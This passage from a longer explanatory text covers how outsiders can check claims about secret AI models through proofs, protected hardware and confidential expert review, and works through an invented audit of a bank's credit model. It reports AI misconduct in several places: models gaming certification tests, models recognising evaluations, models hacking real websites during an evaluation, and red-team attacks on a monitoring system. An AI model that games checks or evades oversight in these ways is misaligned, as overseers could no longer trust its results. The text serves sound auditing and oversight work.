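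Some of the defences also interfere with experiments. If a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface discards the reasoning that followed. This makes it harder to trick a model into revealing its reasoning, but it also means an assessor can't change one fact, keep the earlier reasoning, and see which later steps depended on that fact.

Honest testing can look like distillation as well. Anthropic watches for large numbers of repetitive prompts about one narrow task, and an assessor who submits 10,000 CVs twice with different names produces that pattern. OpenAI bans thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An assessor can avoid a ban by registering with the developer and arranging to run a small share of the test through ordinary accounts, which the assessor identifies only afterwards.

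None of this requires the developer to publish the reasoning. It could let the assessor read the reasoning on the developer's computers, or run the hint test itself and release only how often the reasoning mentioned the hint.

### Publishing totals and running the test

Published totals reveal very little. A count of defaults among 2,000 borrowers has 2,001 possible values, so it carries at most 11 bits of information, whereas the 21 numbers in a points formula that uses 20 facts take up 672 bits, at 32 bits each. A competitor may learn from the count that the bank's model is good, but not how to build one.

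Totals reveal more when outsiders can choose the groups. If a bank reports that its model approves 600 of 1,000 named applicants, and then that it approves 599 of the 999 who remain when one is left out, the model must have approved the missing person. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because both groups are large. The developer and the assessor can prevent it by fixing the list of groups before the test, at the same time as they agree on the pass mark.

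Letting an assessor test a model is riskier for its owner than publishing the result. An assessor who sends 10,000 applications to a simple credit model and sees the scores has far more than the 21 scores needed to copy it. Approval rates and name-swap tests require only the model's decisions, so the owner can reasonably withhold the scores when an assessor is checking those.

The assessor also has test cases to keep secret. Each query reveals one to the developer, which can store it and use it to train its next model. If the developer runs the test itself and reports only totals, it still sees the cases, and the assessor has to trust its count.

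### Publishing a certificate and making the proof

A certificate can reveal even less than a default rate. If a bank announces that a higher income, all else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal, its competitors learn only what they probably assumed already. More detailed guarantees reveal more. A promise that a £1,000 difference in income never changes the score by more than 2 points limits how heavily the model can weigh income, and in a points formula the tightest such promise reveals the weight itself. A proof that a decision stays the same for all applications close to a given one reveals the decision for each of them, so thousands of these certificates could help a competitor map the model.

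The proof behind the certificate gives away more than the certificate does. For the two-unit network, the proof was a formula for each of the four cases, so anyone who reads it has the network. Most verifiers also need the weights, so the assessor has to either obtain the whole model or rely on the developer to run the verifier.

Encryption, the standard example of trust based on proof, avoids this difficulty because its designers can publish the method and keep only a short key secret. Experts can check the proof without the key. A credit model has no such key, because the proof is about the weights themselves, which the bank wants to hide. Zero-knowledge proofs can let the bank prove a claim about the weights without revealing them, but they require extra computation.

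Randomised smoothing needs only query access to the model, but certifying one input takes about 100,000 queries. An outside assessor who made that many queries to a small model could probably use the answers to copy it.

| Evidence | Access needed to produce it | What it reveals | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Queries for counterfactuals, LIME and Shapley values; usually the weights for gradients and internal tools | The reasons for one decision; with enough explanations, a copy of a simple model; sometimes the applicant's data | The applicant, anyone who obtains the report, and competitors who pose as applicants |
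| Performance evidence | Queries, and the right answer for each case | A few numbers if the developer publishes only totals; every answer during the test | The public sees the totals, whoever runs the test sees the answers, and the developer usually sees the test cases |
| Formal guarantee | The weights, except for randomised smoothing | One property if the developer publishes only the certificate; the whole model during the proof | Readers of the certificate learn the property, and whoever runs the verifier has the model |

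## Checking claims about a model that stays secret

There are three ways to check a claim about a model without making the model public or taking the developer's word for the result. The developer can prove the claim cryptographically, run the assessor's test on hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, or open its records to an expert who keeps them confidential. A cryptographic proof requires the least trust and the most computation.

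### Sealing a model with a commitment

Kroll, Huey and colleagues brought the cryptographic approach to lawyers' attention in 2017, in *Accountable Algorithms*. They wanted a public body to be able to show that it had fixed its rule before it saw the cases and had applied the same rule to everyone. One of their examples was the American visa lottery, whose results the State Department had to cancel in 2011 because a programming error had favoured people who applied in the first two days. Publishing the source code would not be enough, because an outsider can't tell whether the published program is the one that ran. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the body publish a commitment to its rule in advance and later prove that each decision followed from that rule.

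A commitment cryptographically fixes a model without revealing it. In a simple version, the developer puts the weights and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the string, or find different weights that give the same string. The random number is essential for small models. The points formula 5 + 30 × income + 20 × record, for example, contains only three numbers. If each is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are about a million possible formulas, and without the random number a competitor could hash them all in about a second to see which one matches.

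Some commitments also allow arithmetic on the sealed numbers. A Pedersen commitment to a number w is gʷ × hʳ, where g and h are public, r is random, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The bank publishes one for each number in its formula:

- C₀ = g⁵ × hᵃ
- C₁ = g³⁰ × hᵇ
- C₂ = g²⁰ × hᶜ

Suppose an applicant has both a high income and a clean record. Anyone can multiply the three commitments to get g⁵⁵ × hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ, a commitment to the score of 55. The bank reveals the score and the sum a + b + c, and the applicant checks that they match the product. To claim a score of 40 instead, the bank would have to find another number to replace a + b + c that gives the same product, which experts believe is infeasible. The applicant learns that the score came from the sealed formula, but not how the 55 points divide between the facts. The bank could hide the score too by adding a proof that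 the sealed score is at least 50.

### Proving a statement about sealed weights

That last step needs a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a neural network, the statement might be that the sealed model gets at least 9,600 of 10,000 test cases right. Multiplying commitments isn't enough to check a whole network, so many systems rewrite the network's calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is 1,000 and the assessor's program checks one of 10¹⁸ points at random, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most one in 10¹⁵. The program can therefore check billions of steps without repeating them, and random masks stop the values it receives from revealing the weights.

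In the usual published form, the procedure has four steps:

1. The assessor sends the developer a set of test cases with the right answers.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to its model.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the sealed model meets the agreed pass mark on those cases.
4. With each later decision, the developer sends the customer a proof that the sealed model produced it from the customer's data.

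The fourth step stops the developer from giving customers a worse model than the one it certified. Customers still have to check the data, because a bank that enters the wrong income can prove that it calculated correctly from that figure.

### Certified models that fail on new cases

The first two steps are in the wrong order, because a developer who sees the test cases before sealing the model can prepare a model for them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) describe a model that could earn a certificate of more than 99 per cent accuracy and then get less than 30 per cent right on fresh cases from the same source. Other models had almost no gap between men and women on the test and close to the largest possible gap in use. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not expose the deception, and a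 developer needed to know only part of the test to carry it out.

The researchers examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described. The other three did not specify when the developer sees the test, but suggested using public datasets, which a developer can obtain at any time. The cryptography in these schemes works, and each proof is correct about the test cases. The schemes have the same fault as contaminated benchmarks, and a certificate may make people less likely to look for it.

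The remedy is to swap the steps. The developer seals the model, and only then does the assessor draw the test cases at random, so they are independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues proved what a pass then guarantees. Let t be the target error rate, δ a margin and n the number of cases. The model passes if its error rate on the test is no more than t + δ. The probability that the test rate differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most

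2e^(−2nδ²).

A model with a true rate of t or less will therefore almost certainly pass, and one with a true rate above t + 2δ will almost certainly fail. With 40,000 cases and a margin δ of 1 percentage point, the chance of a mistake in either direction is below 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 cases, the margin has to be 2 points to keep the chance that low.

For the credit model, suppose the assessor wants to be sure that no more than 3 per cent of approved borrowers default. With 40,000 cases, the margin t has to be 1 per cent, so the model passes if no more than 2 per cent default in the test. A model with a true default rate of 2.5 per cent meets the 3 per cent limit but will probably fail the test. The formula requires such a wide margin because it covers every possible error rate. With the standard-error calculation, 10,000 borrowers were enough to pass a model with a measured rate of 2.6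 per cent.

The theorem works for any property that a random sample can estimate well, including differences in approval rates. It does not extend easily to privacy guarantees, which depend on training data that the developer chooses. It also assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the customers. It covers only a single attempt, so the assessor should record how many models the developer has submitted. The developer has now seen the cases, so the next version must be tested on new ones. A pass also does not rule out a hidden backdoor.

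### A fairness proof without test cases

Testing a model on 40,000 cases inside a zero-knowledge proof means proving 40,000 runs of the model, which is slow for a large model. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids these runs by calculating a limit on unfairness from the model's weights and a few statistics about the population, and proving only that calculation. The statistics are the difference between two groups' averages for each fact, and how far individuals can be from their group's average.

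Suppose 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have a high income, and equal shares have a clean record. Under the points formula, their average scores then differ by 30 × 0.1 = 3 points, whoever the individual applicants are. In a network, each layer can magnify differences, so the bound uses the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, as Lipschitz bounds do. Zhang and colleagues proved such a bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier scheme, which proves individual runs, would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

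The bound involves no test that a developer could prepare for, but it has other weaknesses. The researchers suggest taking the statistics from census figures, and a bank's applicants may differ from the general population. The bound also concerns the model's average output, while a bank usually approves everyone above a cut-off. If every man gets an output of 0.55, and half the women get 0.9 and half get 0.2, the averages are equal, but a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 approves all the men and half the women. An assessor should therefore ask for the approval rates as well.

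### Proofs for large language models

In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its researchers built with colleagues at universities and the cryptography firm StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each word piece. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 word pieces, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

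Pogorelec (2026) gives performance figures for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sealing the model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100, a standard data-centre chip, then proves about 110 word pieces a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 pieces is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Per chip, proving takes 72 to 94 times as long as running the model normally.

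At that rate, a test with 10,000 requests of this length would take about 26 hours on one chip and produce 188 gigabytes of proofs. A developer could afford this once per release, but could not afford to prove every reply to every customer. It could instead seal all its replies and prove a random 1 per cent of them on demand, which would raise its computing costs to somewhat less than double. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of replies, 100 random checks would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it.

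FlashProve also has a more basic limitation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that full proofs of this kind cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas companies serve models that use rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when two words are almost equally likely, and an honest company then can't prove its own reply. The software may also contain mistakes. The team verified its protocol with the proof checker Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program all match.

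Faster methods often give up secrecy or completeness:

| Method | Time to prove | Time to check | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Exact agreement with the model in use |
| Random spot checks, from the same comparison | About 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | Each proof contains some of the weights |
| Song's spot checks, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | 10 milliseconds | Some wrong computation can pass |

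*Sable* (2026) describes another fast system, which reproduces a model's rounding exactly but does not yet hide the weights. It would suit an open model that a customer rents.

Song keeps the weights hidden and works with the model as companies serve it, but proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation. The default setting would catch a company that used a cheaper model for a whole reply, but a company could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass, for example by using the cheaper model for 49 per cent of the words. If at least half is wrong, each random check has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing it, so 105 checks all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This many checks are needed because a dishonest company can keep generating proofs in private until one passes. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is below 2⁻⁴⁰. Lowering the tolerated share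 of wrong computation from 50 to 10 per cent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

These proofs establish only which model produced a reply. They are useful to an assessor who has tested the sealed model, because they show that the test result applies to the product. If nobody has tested it, customers know only that they are all getting the same model.

### Running the test on protected hardware

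Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The chip can also sign a certificate, known as an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. An assessor and a developer can use it as follows:

1. They agree on a test program, read its source code, and each calculate the fingerprint of the finished program.
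2. The machine loads the program and produces a certificate with the fingerprint, signed with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. Each side checks the certificate. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the assessor sends the encrypted test cases. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed totals, together with a commitment to the model it tested.

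The developer never sees the test cases, so the assessor can use them again. The program can also do things that are impractical in a zero-knowledge proof, such as using the weights to search for harmful inputs. It runs at close to normal speed. In 2024 Phala, a company that sells this kind of service, measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical language-model queries on H100 chips.

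Both sides should limit what the program may release. A "default rate" with 10,000 decimal places could leak part of the model, so the developer should allow only whole-number counts. The assessor must make sure the program keeps no copy of the test cases.

This method is faster, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker. Song notes that its security depends on the maker's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and nobody being able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on protected machines with Intel and AMD processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between processor and memory, and in some cases extracted the keys that sign certificates. Someone with such a key can forge a certificate for a test that never ran.

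The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. A machine held by a third party would be safer. The method also requires suitable chips, and Song writes that this kind of protection does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which some large developers use.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many model providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. The protected hardware may not have failed, because a fault elsewhere in a service can also expose prompts. Miller recommends public logs of certificates and code changes, so that an auditor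 can later check what ran on a given day. Somebody still has to read the code, because a program with a backdoor can have a genuine certificate.

### Showing everything to an expert in confidence

Many important questions can't be answered by running a test program. An assessor who wants to know whether a company's safety report leaves out bad news has to read the evidence behind it and talk to the staff. A developer can allow this under a confidentiality agreement, much as a court may examine a disputed secret in private.

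The evaluation group METR has checked Anthropic's claims against non-public information several times. The two sides first agree on the questions and on who decides what to publish. METR then receives drafts and internal data, asks for more, and writes its assessment. Anthropic marks what must stay secret, and METR publishes the rest with a statement about the redactions. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. Most METR staff cannot see information at the strictest level.

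In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misconduct that Anthropic's tests had missed, and said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

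METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR again had non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

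In November, METR compared the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that a speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible. No test of the model could have revealed this difference. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

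The larger assessment that METR published the same day took 11 weeks and about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems, and Anthropic removed from the assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

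### What a reader can conclude from a verdict

A reader who sees only the verdict must rely on the reviewer's judgement, and an approval is stronger evidence of safety if the reviewer would probably have rejected an unsafe model. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. If a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an approval should raise their estimate of the chance that it is safe to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If the reviewer instead approves 80 per cent of unsafe models, the estimate should rise to only 53 per cent.

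Nobody knows these rates for METR, but its record gives some indication. A group that publishes a finding that a report failed to support its own conclusion is more believable when it approves another report. It also matters who could have stopped publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

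The statement about redactions affects how much a reader has to take on trust. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers can follow most of the argument themselves. In a 2025 pilot, METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. For the November assessment, readers know that important evidence is missing and roughly what kind it was. They can reasonably believe that METR found signs of a considerable speed-up, but they can't check the factor of two or tell whether a new fact would change it.

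A developer could make such a verdict more convincing by giving a second group the same access and having both groups write down their conclusions before comparing them. If they agreed, the result would be less likely to depend on one group's reading of ambiguous evidence, but their agreement would not help if the developer had withheld the same document from both.

### Whether queries are enough

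Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an assessor who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. With queries alone, finding an input that produces a forbidden answer is largely trial and error, whereas an assessor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input make that answer more likely. Having the weights also lets the assessor examine the values the model computes internally, and train it a little further to see whether it has abilities that earlier training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want assessors to see the model's documentation, its training data, the developer's own test results and similar material, because these show where to look for problems.

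The model's decisions are enough for many audits that concern frequency, such as measuring a gap in approval rates, as long as the tested model is the one in use. They aren't enough when the assessor is looking for a rare failure that nobody has described yet.

Another reply is that white-box methods, such as Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity, are still too unreliable to be the main defence. But an assessor with the weights can still run every black-box test. Readers may wrongly assume, though, that an audit with full access would have found everything.

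The most serious objection is that every additional person with access to the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues anticipated this objection and proposed that assessors either work on the developer's premises or run their methods remotely on the developer's computers and receive only the results. Protected hardware suits the second arrangement. Zero-knowledge proofs are only a partial solution. A developer can prove a fairness bound that depends on the weights without revealing them, but the assessor has to choose the property beforehand and can't investigate anything unexpected.

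METR's experience supports the request for material outside the model. It based its most important criticisms of Anthropic on survey answers, internal figures and the private version of a report. Outsiders can't query the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, but METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking that system and had found several new weaknesses.

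An assessor who can only query a model can still reject it, because one clear failure may be enough. A favourable report should state how many queries the assessor sent, who chose them, and what the developer refused to show.

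## A worked assessment of a secret credit model

Consider an invented case, in which the bank, the vendor and all the numbers are fictional. An American bank with $60 billion in assets wants to replace its old points formula for home loans with a vendor's neural network. The network takes 20 facts about an applicant, estimates the chance of default within two years, and converts it into a score from 0 to 100. A 10 per cent chance of default gives a score of 60, the bank's pass mark. The vendor won't hand over the weights, so the bank hires an assessor to check three claims:

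1. A higher income never lowers the score.
2. The default predictions are accurate, no more than 3 per cent of approved borrowers default, and approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 3 percentage points.
3. Every refused applicant can learn what would have changed the result.

The first claim needs a proof, the second needs measurements, and the third needs a counterfactual explanation for each refusal.

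### What bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, three federal supervisors replaced the guidance on model risk that American banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

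The vendor's second claim falls under outcomes analysis. The proof and the explanations bear on conceptual soundness. For that, the guidance accepts interpretability measures or comparisons with other models if a theoretical analysis is impractical. None of the three claims concerns monitoring, so the assessor has to add it.

Under the guidance, the same principles apply even if a vendor withholds its code, data and methods. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, have somebody validate the model, and keep checking it in use. The guidance doesn't explain how to do this if the vendor refuses to cooperate. It gives the bank no right to see anything, so the bank's main leverage is that it can decline to buy the model.

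Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, and the new text has no section on credit scoring.

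### Proving the income claim

The assessor's first problem was the specification. The network's inputs include both income and the ratio of debt to income. If income rises while every other input, including the ratio, stays the same, the applicant's debts must have grown. The obvious specification would therefore compare the applicant with someone who earns more but also owes more.

The assessor wrote two specifications instead. One required that a higher income with the same ratio never lower the score, and the other that a lower ratio with the same income never lower it. When someone's income rises and their debts don't, their ratio falls. This change can be split into the two steps the specifications cover, and the score can't fall at either, so the two proofs together establish the intended claim. Both specifications allowed drops of less than 0.001 points, which rounding could cause.

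The assessor asked for the weights. The vendor objected that the weights were its product and that the assessor also worked for the vendor's competitors. They agreed that the vendor would seal the weights with a commitment and load them onto protected hardware at a third party's premises, where two verifiers with no shared code would run. For each of 64 ranges of income and debt, the machine would release only a verdict and any counterexample. The assessor also submitted two deliberately broken networks, and both verifiers rejected them.

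On the first run, the verifiers proved both properties in 61 ranges, timed out in two, and found a counterexample in the remaining one. Raising one applicant's income from $212,000 to $215,000 lowered the score from 71.4 to 71.1. The vendor asked the assessor to overlook this, since the applicant would have been approved either way. The assessor refused, because the claim was that this would never happen, and a similar drop near the pass mark could turn an approval into a refusal. The vendor retrained the network and sealed version 2, and both verifiers completed all the proofs for it.

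The proofs covered only incomes up to $500,000. The properties they established would also hold for a network that gave everyone a score of 50.

### Measuring defaults and approvals

To test the second claim, the assessor wanted to submit old applications and read the scores. The vendor objected that 20,000 scored applications would be enough to train a good copy of the model. The bank also objected, because the vendor could use the bank's records to train its next model. Both accepted a test on the same protected machine, which would release only totals for groups they had agreed on beforehand. The assessor drew the cases after the vendor sealed version 2.

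One sample contained 20,000 past loans whose outcomes the bank knew. Version 2 would have approved 16,000 of them.

| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 9,000 | 99 | 104 |
| 2% to 5% | 5,000 | 160 | 158 |
| 5% to 10% | 2,000 | 140 | 154 |

The 14 extra defaults in the riskiest group were well within the margin of error of about 22. Overall, 416 borrowers, or 2.6 per cent, defaulted (95 per cent interval: 2.4 to 2.8), so the model met the limit of 3 per cent.

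The other sample contained 20,000 recent applications, half from men and half from women. American lenders generally have to record the sex of people who apply for home loans, so the bank had the data. Version 2 approved 62.0 per cent of the men and 60.9 per cent of the women. The interval for the gap ran from −0.2 to 2.4 points, so the model met that limit as well.

The default test had a serious gap, because every past loan had gone to someone the old formula approved. Version 2 approved 900 recent applicants whom the old formula had refused, about 7 per cent of its approvals, and nobody knew how reliably they would repay. If one in ten of them defaulted, and everyone else defaulted at the measured rate, the overall rate would be 3.1 per cent and the vendor's claim would be false.

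### Explaining the refusals

The assessor asked for unlimited queries to search for counterfactuals. The vendor objected that competitors posing as applicants could use counterfactuals to copy the model. It offered to run the search itself and give each refused applicant one change that would have been enough for approval. The search would consider only facts that people could alter within a year, such as their deposit or their other debts.

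The assessor accepted this for applicants, but asked the vendor for more information in confidence. For a random sample of 500 refusals, the vendor would also supply the closest change of any kind, including changes that no applicant could make. The assessor could then rerun the applications on the protected machine.

For 471 of the 500 applicants, the search found a change they could make within a year, and all 471 changes reversed the decision when the assessor tried them. It found none for the other 29. The third claim was therefore true for 94 per cent of the sample, and the bank would have to tell the rest that no such change would be enough.

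Even if an explanation was correct, an applicant might spend a year saving for a larger deposit and then find that the vendor had updated the model. The assessor recommended that the bank honour its letters for 12 months, provided nothing else in the application had got worse. Nobody tested whether applicants understood the letters. The bank still had to give each of them the specific reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

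### A stand-in for sex

For six of the 500 refused applicants, the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal was to how long their current name had been on their credit file. Five of the six were women. All six would have read in their letters that a larger deposit would be enough. This was true, but the search for useful advice had left out the name because applicants cannot change how long it has been on file.

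Six cases could have been a coincidence, so the assessor went back to the recent applications. Of the 10,000 women, 400 had changed their name in the last five years, compared with 40 of the 10,000 men. Version 2 approved 152 of those 400 women, or 38 per cent, against 61.9 per cent of the other women. The assessor then reran the 400 applications with the age of the name set to ten years and everything else the same. The model approved 240, so it had refused 88 women a loan because of the age of their name.

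The earlier results were all still correct. A higher income never lowered these women's scores. The 88 lost loans lowered the approval rate for women overall by 0.9 points, well within the 3-point limit on the approval-rate gap. A stricter limit would have been a clumsy remedy, because it would also have caught differences with other causes.

The vendor argued that how long a borrower had had their name helped to predict default. The assessor checked the past loans, which included 600 borrowers who had recently changed their names. Version 2 predicted 57 defaults among them, but only 19 occurred. It probably overestimated the risk because a new name often starts a new credit file, and the network had learned to treat short files as risky. The group was too small for this error to affect the model's overall accuracy.

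The vendor pointed out, fairly, that version 2 had met every limit in the agreement. The bank rejected it anyway, since American law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status and the bank would be responsible for the refusals. The two sides could have avoided the dispute by agreeing beforehand what would happen if a stand-in for a protected trait appeared.

For version 3, the vendor joined up credit files under earlier names and removed the age of the name from the inputs. None of the results for version 2 carried over, so the assessor repeated the proofs and ran the tests on fresh cases. The default rate was again 2.6 per cent. The new model approved 250 of 420 women with a recent change of name, or 59.5 per cent, and 61.9 per cent of the other women. The interval for that difference was −2.4 to 7.2 points. With only 420 women in the first group, the assessor could not rule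 out that another input, such as time at the current address, was still acting as a weaker stand-in.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

The assessor now had several results, but the bank needed a single answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which an argument is the rule that connects a claim to its supporting evidence and smaller claims. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram so that critics can challenge one connection at a time.

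The main claim, that the bank could under certain conditions use version 3 to decide home loans for the next 12 months, depended on five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | What could break the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher income never lowers the score | Proofs from two verifiers | The two specifications together cover a real rise in income | A mistake that both verifiers share |
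| Few approved borrowers default | 2.6% of tested loans | Future borrowers resemble past ones | People the old formula refused; a recession |
| The model treats men and women alike | Approval rates and the name test | The tests cover the likely causes of a difference | A stand-in that nobody looked for |
| Refused applicants learn what to change | Reruns with the stated changes | The bank honours its letters | An applicant's other facts get worse |
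| Customers get the model that passed | The commitment, with random checks on live decisions | A substitute would fail a check | The bank stops checking |

The vendor's offer did not include the last claim, but without it the rest of the evidence might have described a different model from the one in use. The layout also shows that evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. Testing 100,000 more loans would have strengthened the second row but done nothing about the names.

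A long argument can be much weaker than any of its parts. If each of the five claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent. The person who writes a safety case may also want it to succeed. In their guidance, the supervisors recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed. An outside assessor usually lacks that standing, so the bank put one of its own executives in charge of acting on the report.

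The assessor recommended approval with conditions. In the first year, the bank would lend to no more than 50 people a month whom the old formula would have refused, and track them separately. It would also count early missed payments, expecting 32 among the 4,000 loans it made each quarter, and investigate if there were 45 or more. If the model was working as expected, a count that high would occur in about 2 per cent of quarters. If missed payments rose by half, the bank would have about a 70 per cent chance of noticing in any one quarter.

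The report also listed what the vendor had withheld. The assessor never saw the weights and got only a two-page summary of the training data. The assessor acknowledged that this made the review of conceptual soundness incomplete.

### A frontier language model

The April guidance would not have applied if the vendor had offered a language model, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly changing. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examiners, aimed mainly at such systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests rating the risk of a use by its possible consequences, how independently the system acts and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues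 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework contains no enforceable requirements either.

The income claim has no counterpart for a frontier model as a whole, because text has no general equivalent of income, a quantity that should push every answer in one direction. Verifiers also can't handle models of that size. The promise to refused applicants has no general counterpart either. An assessor can delete a sentence from a request and run the model again, but a long task has no short list of facts to vary and often no single decision to reverse. Measurement carries over best, since an assessor could count approvals and defaults in the same way if the language model decided home loans. But developers also have to judge the risk of a catastrophe without waiting for catastrophes to happen, and their models may recognise a test.

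Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a safety argument of this kind, with eight main claims about misalignment, or harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them act against their developer without getting caught. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls this kind of claim an inability argument. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The evidence for these claims comes from experience with earlier models, analysis of the training process, tests of the models' behaviour and monitoring of their use inside the company.

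The argument depends heavily on the first claim. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the company concedes many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. An argument based on inability also stops holding as models improve. An earlier *Risk Report* (February 2026) relied partly on the models' limited ability to reason without writing out their reasoning, and that ability has since grown.

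Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This objection is strong because much of the argument treats a lack of detected misconduct as evidence that little occurred.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The bank's assessor could compare 2.6 per cent with a limit of 3, but no comparable calculation separates "low" from "very low". In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable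 and Mythos 5.2*, described marginal ratings of this kind as "a function of vibes", but tentatively agreed that the risk from the next model was still low.

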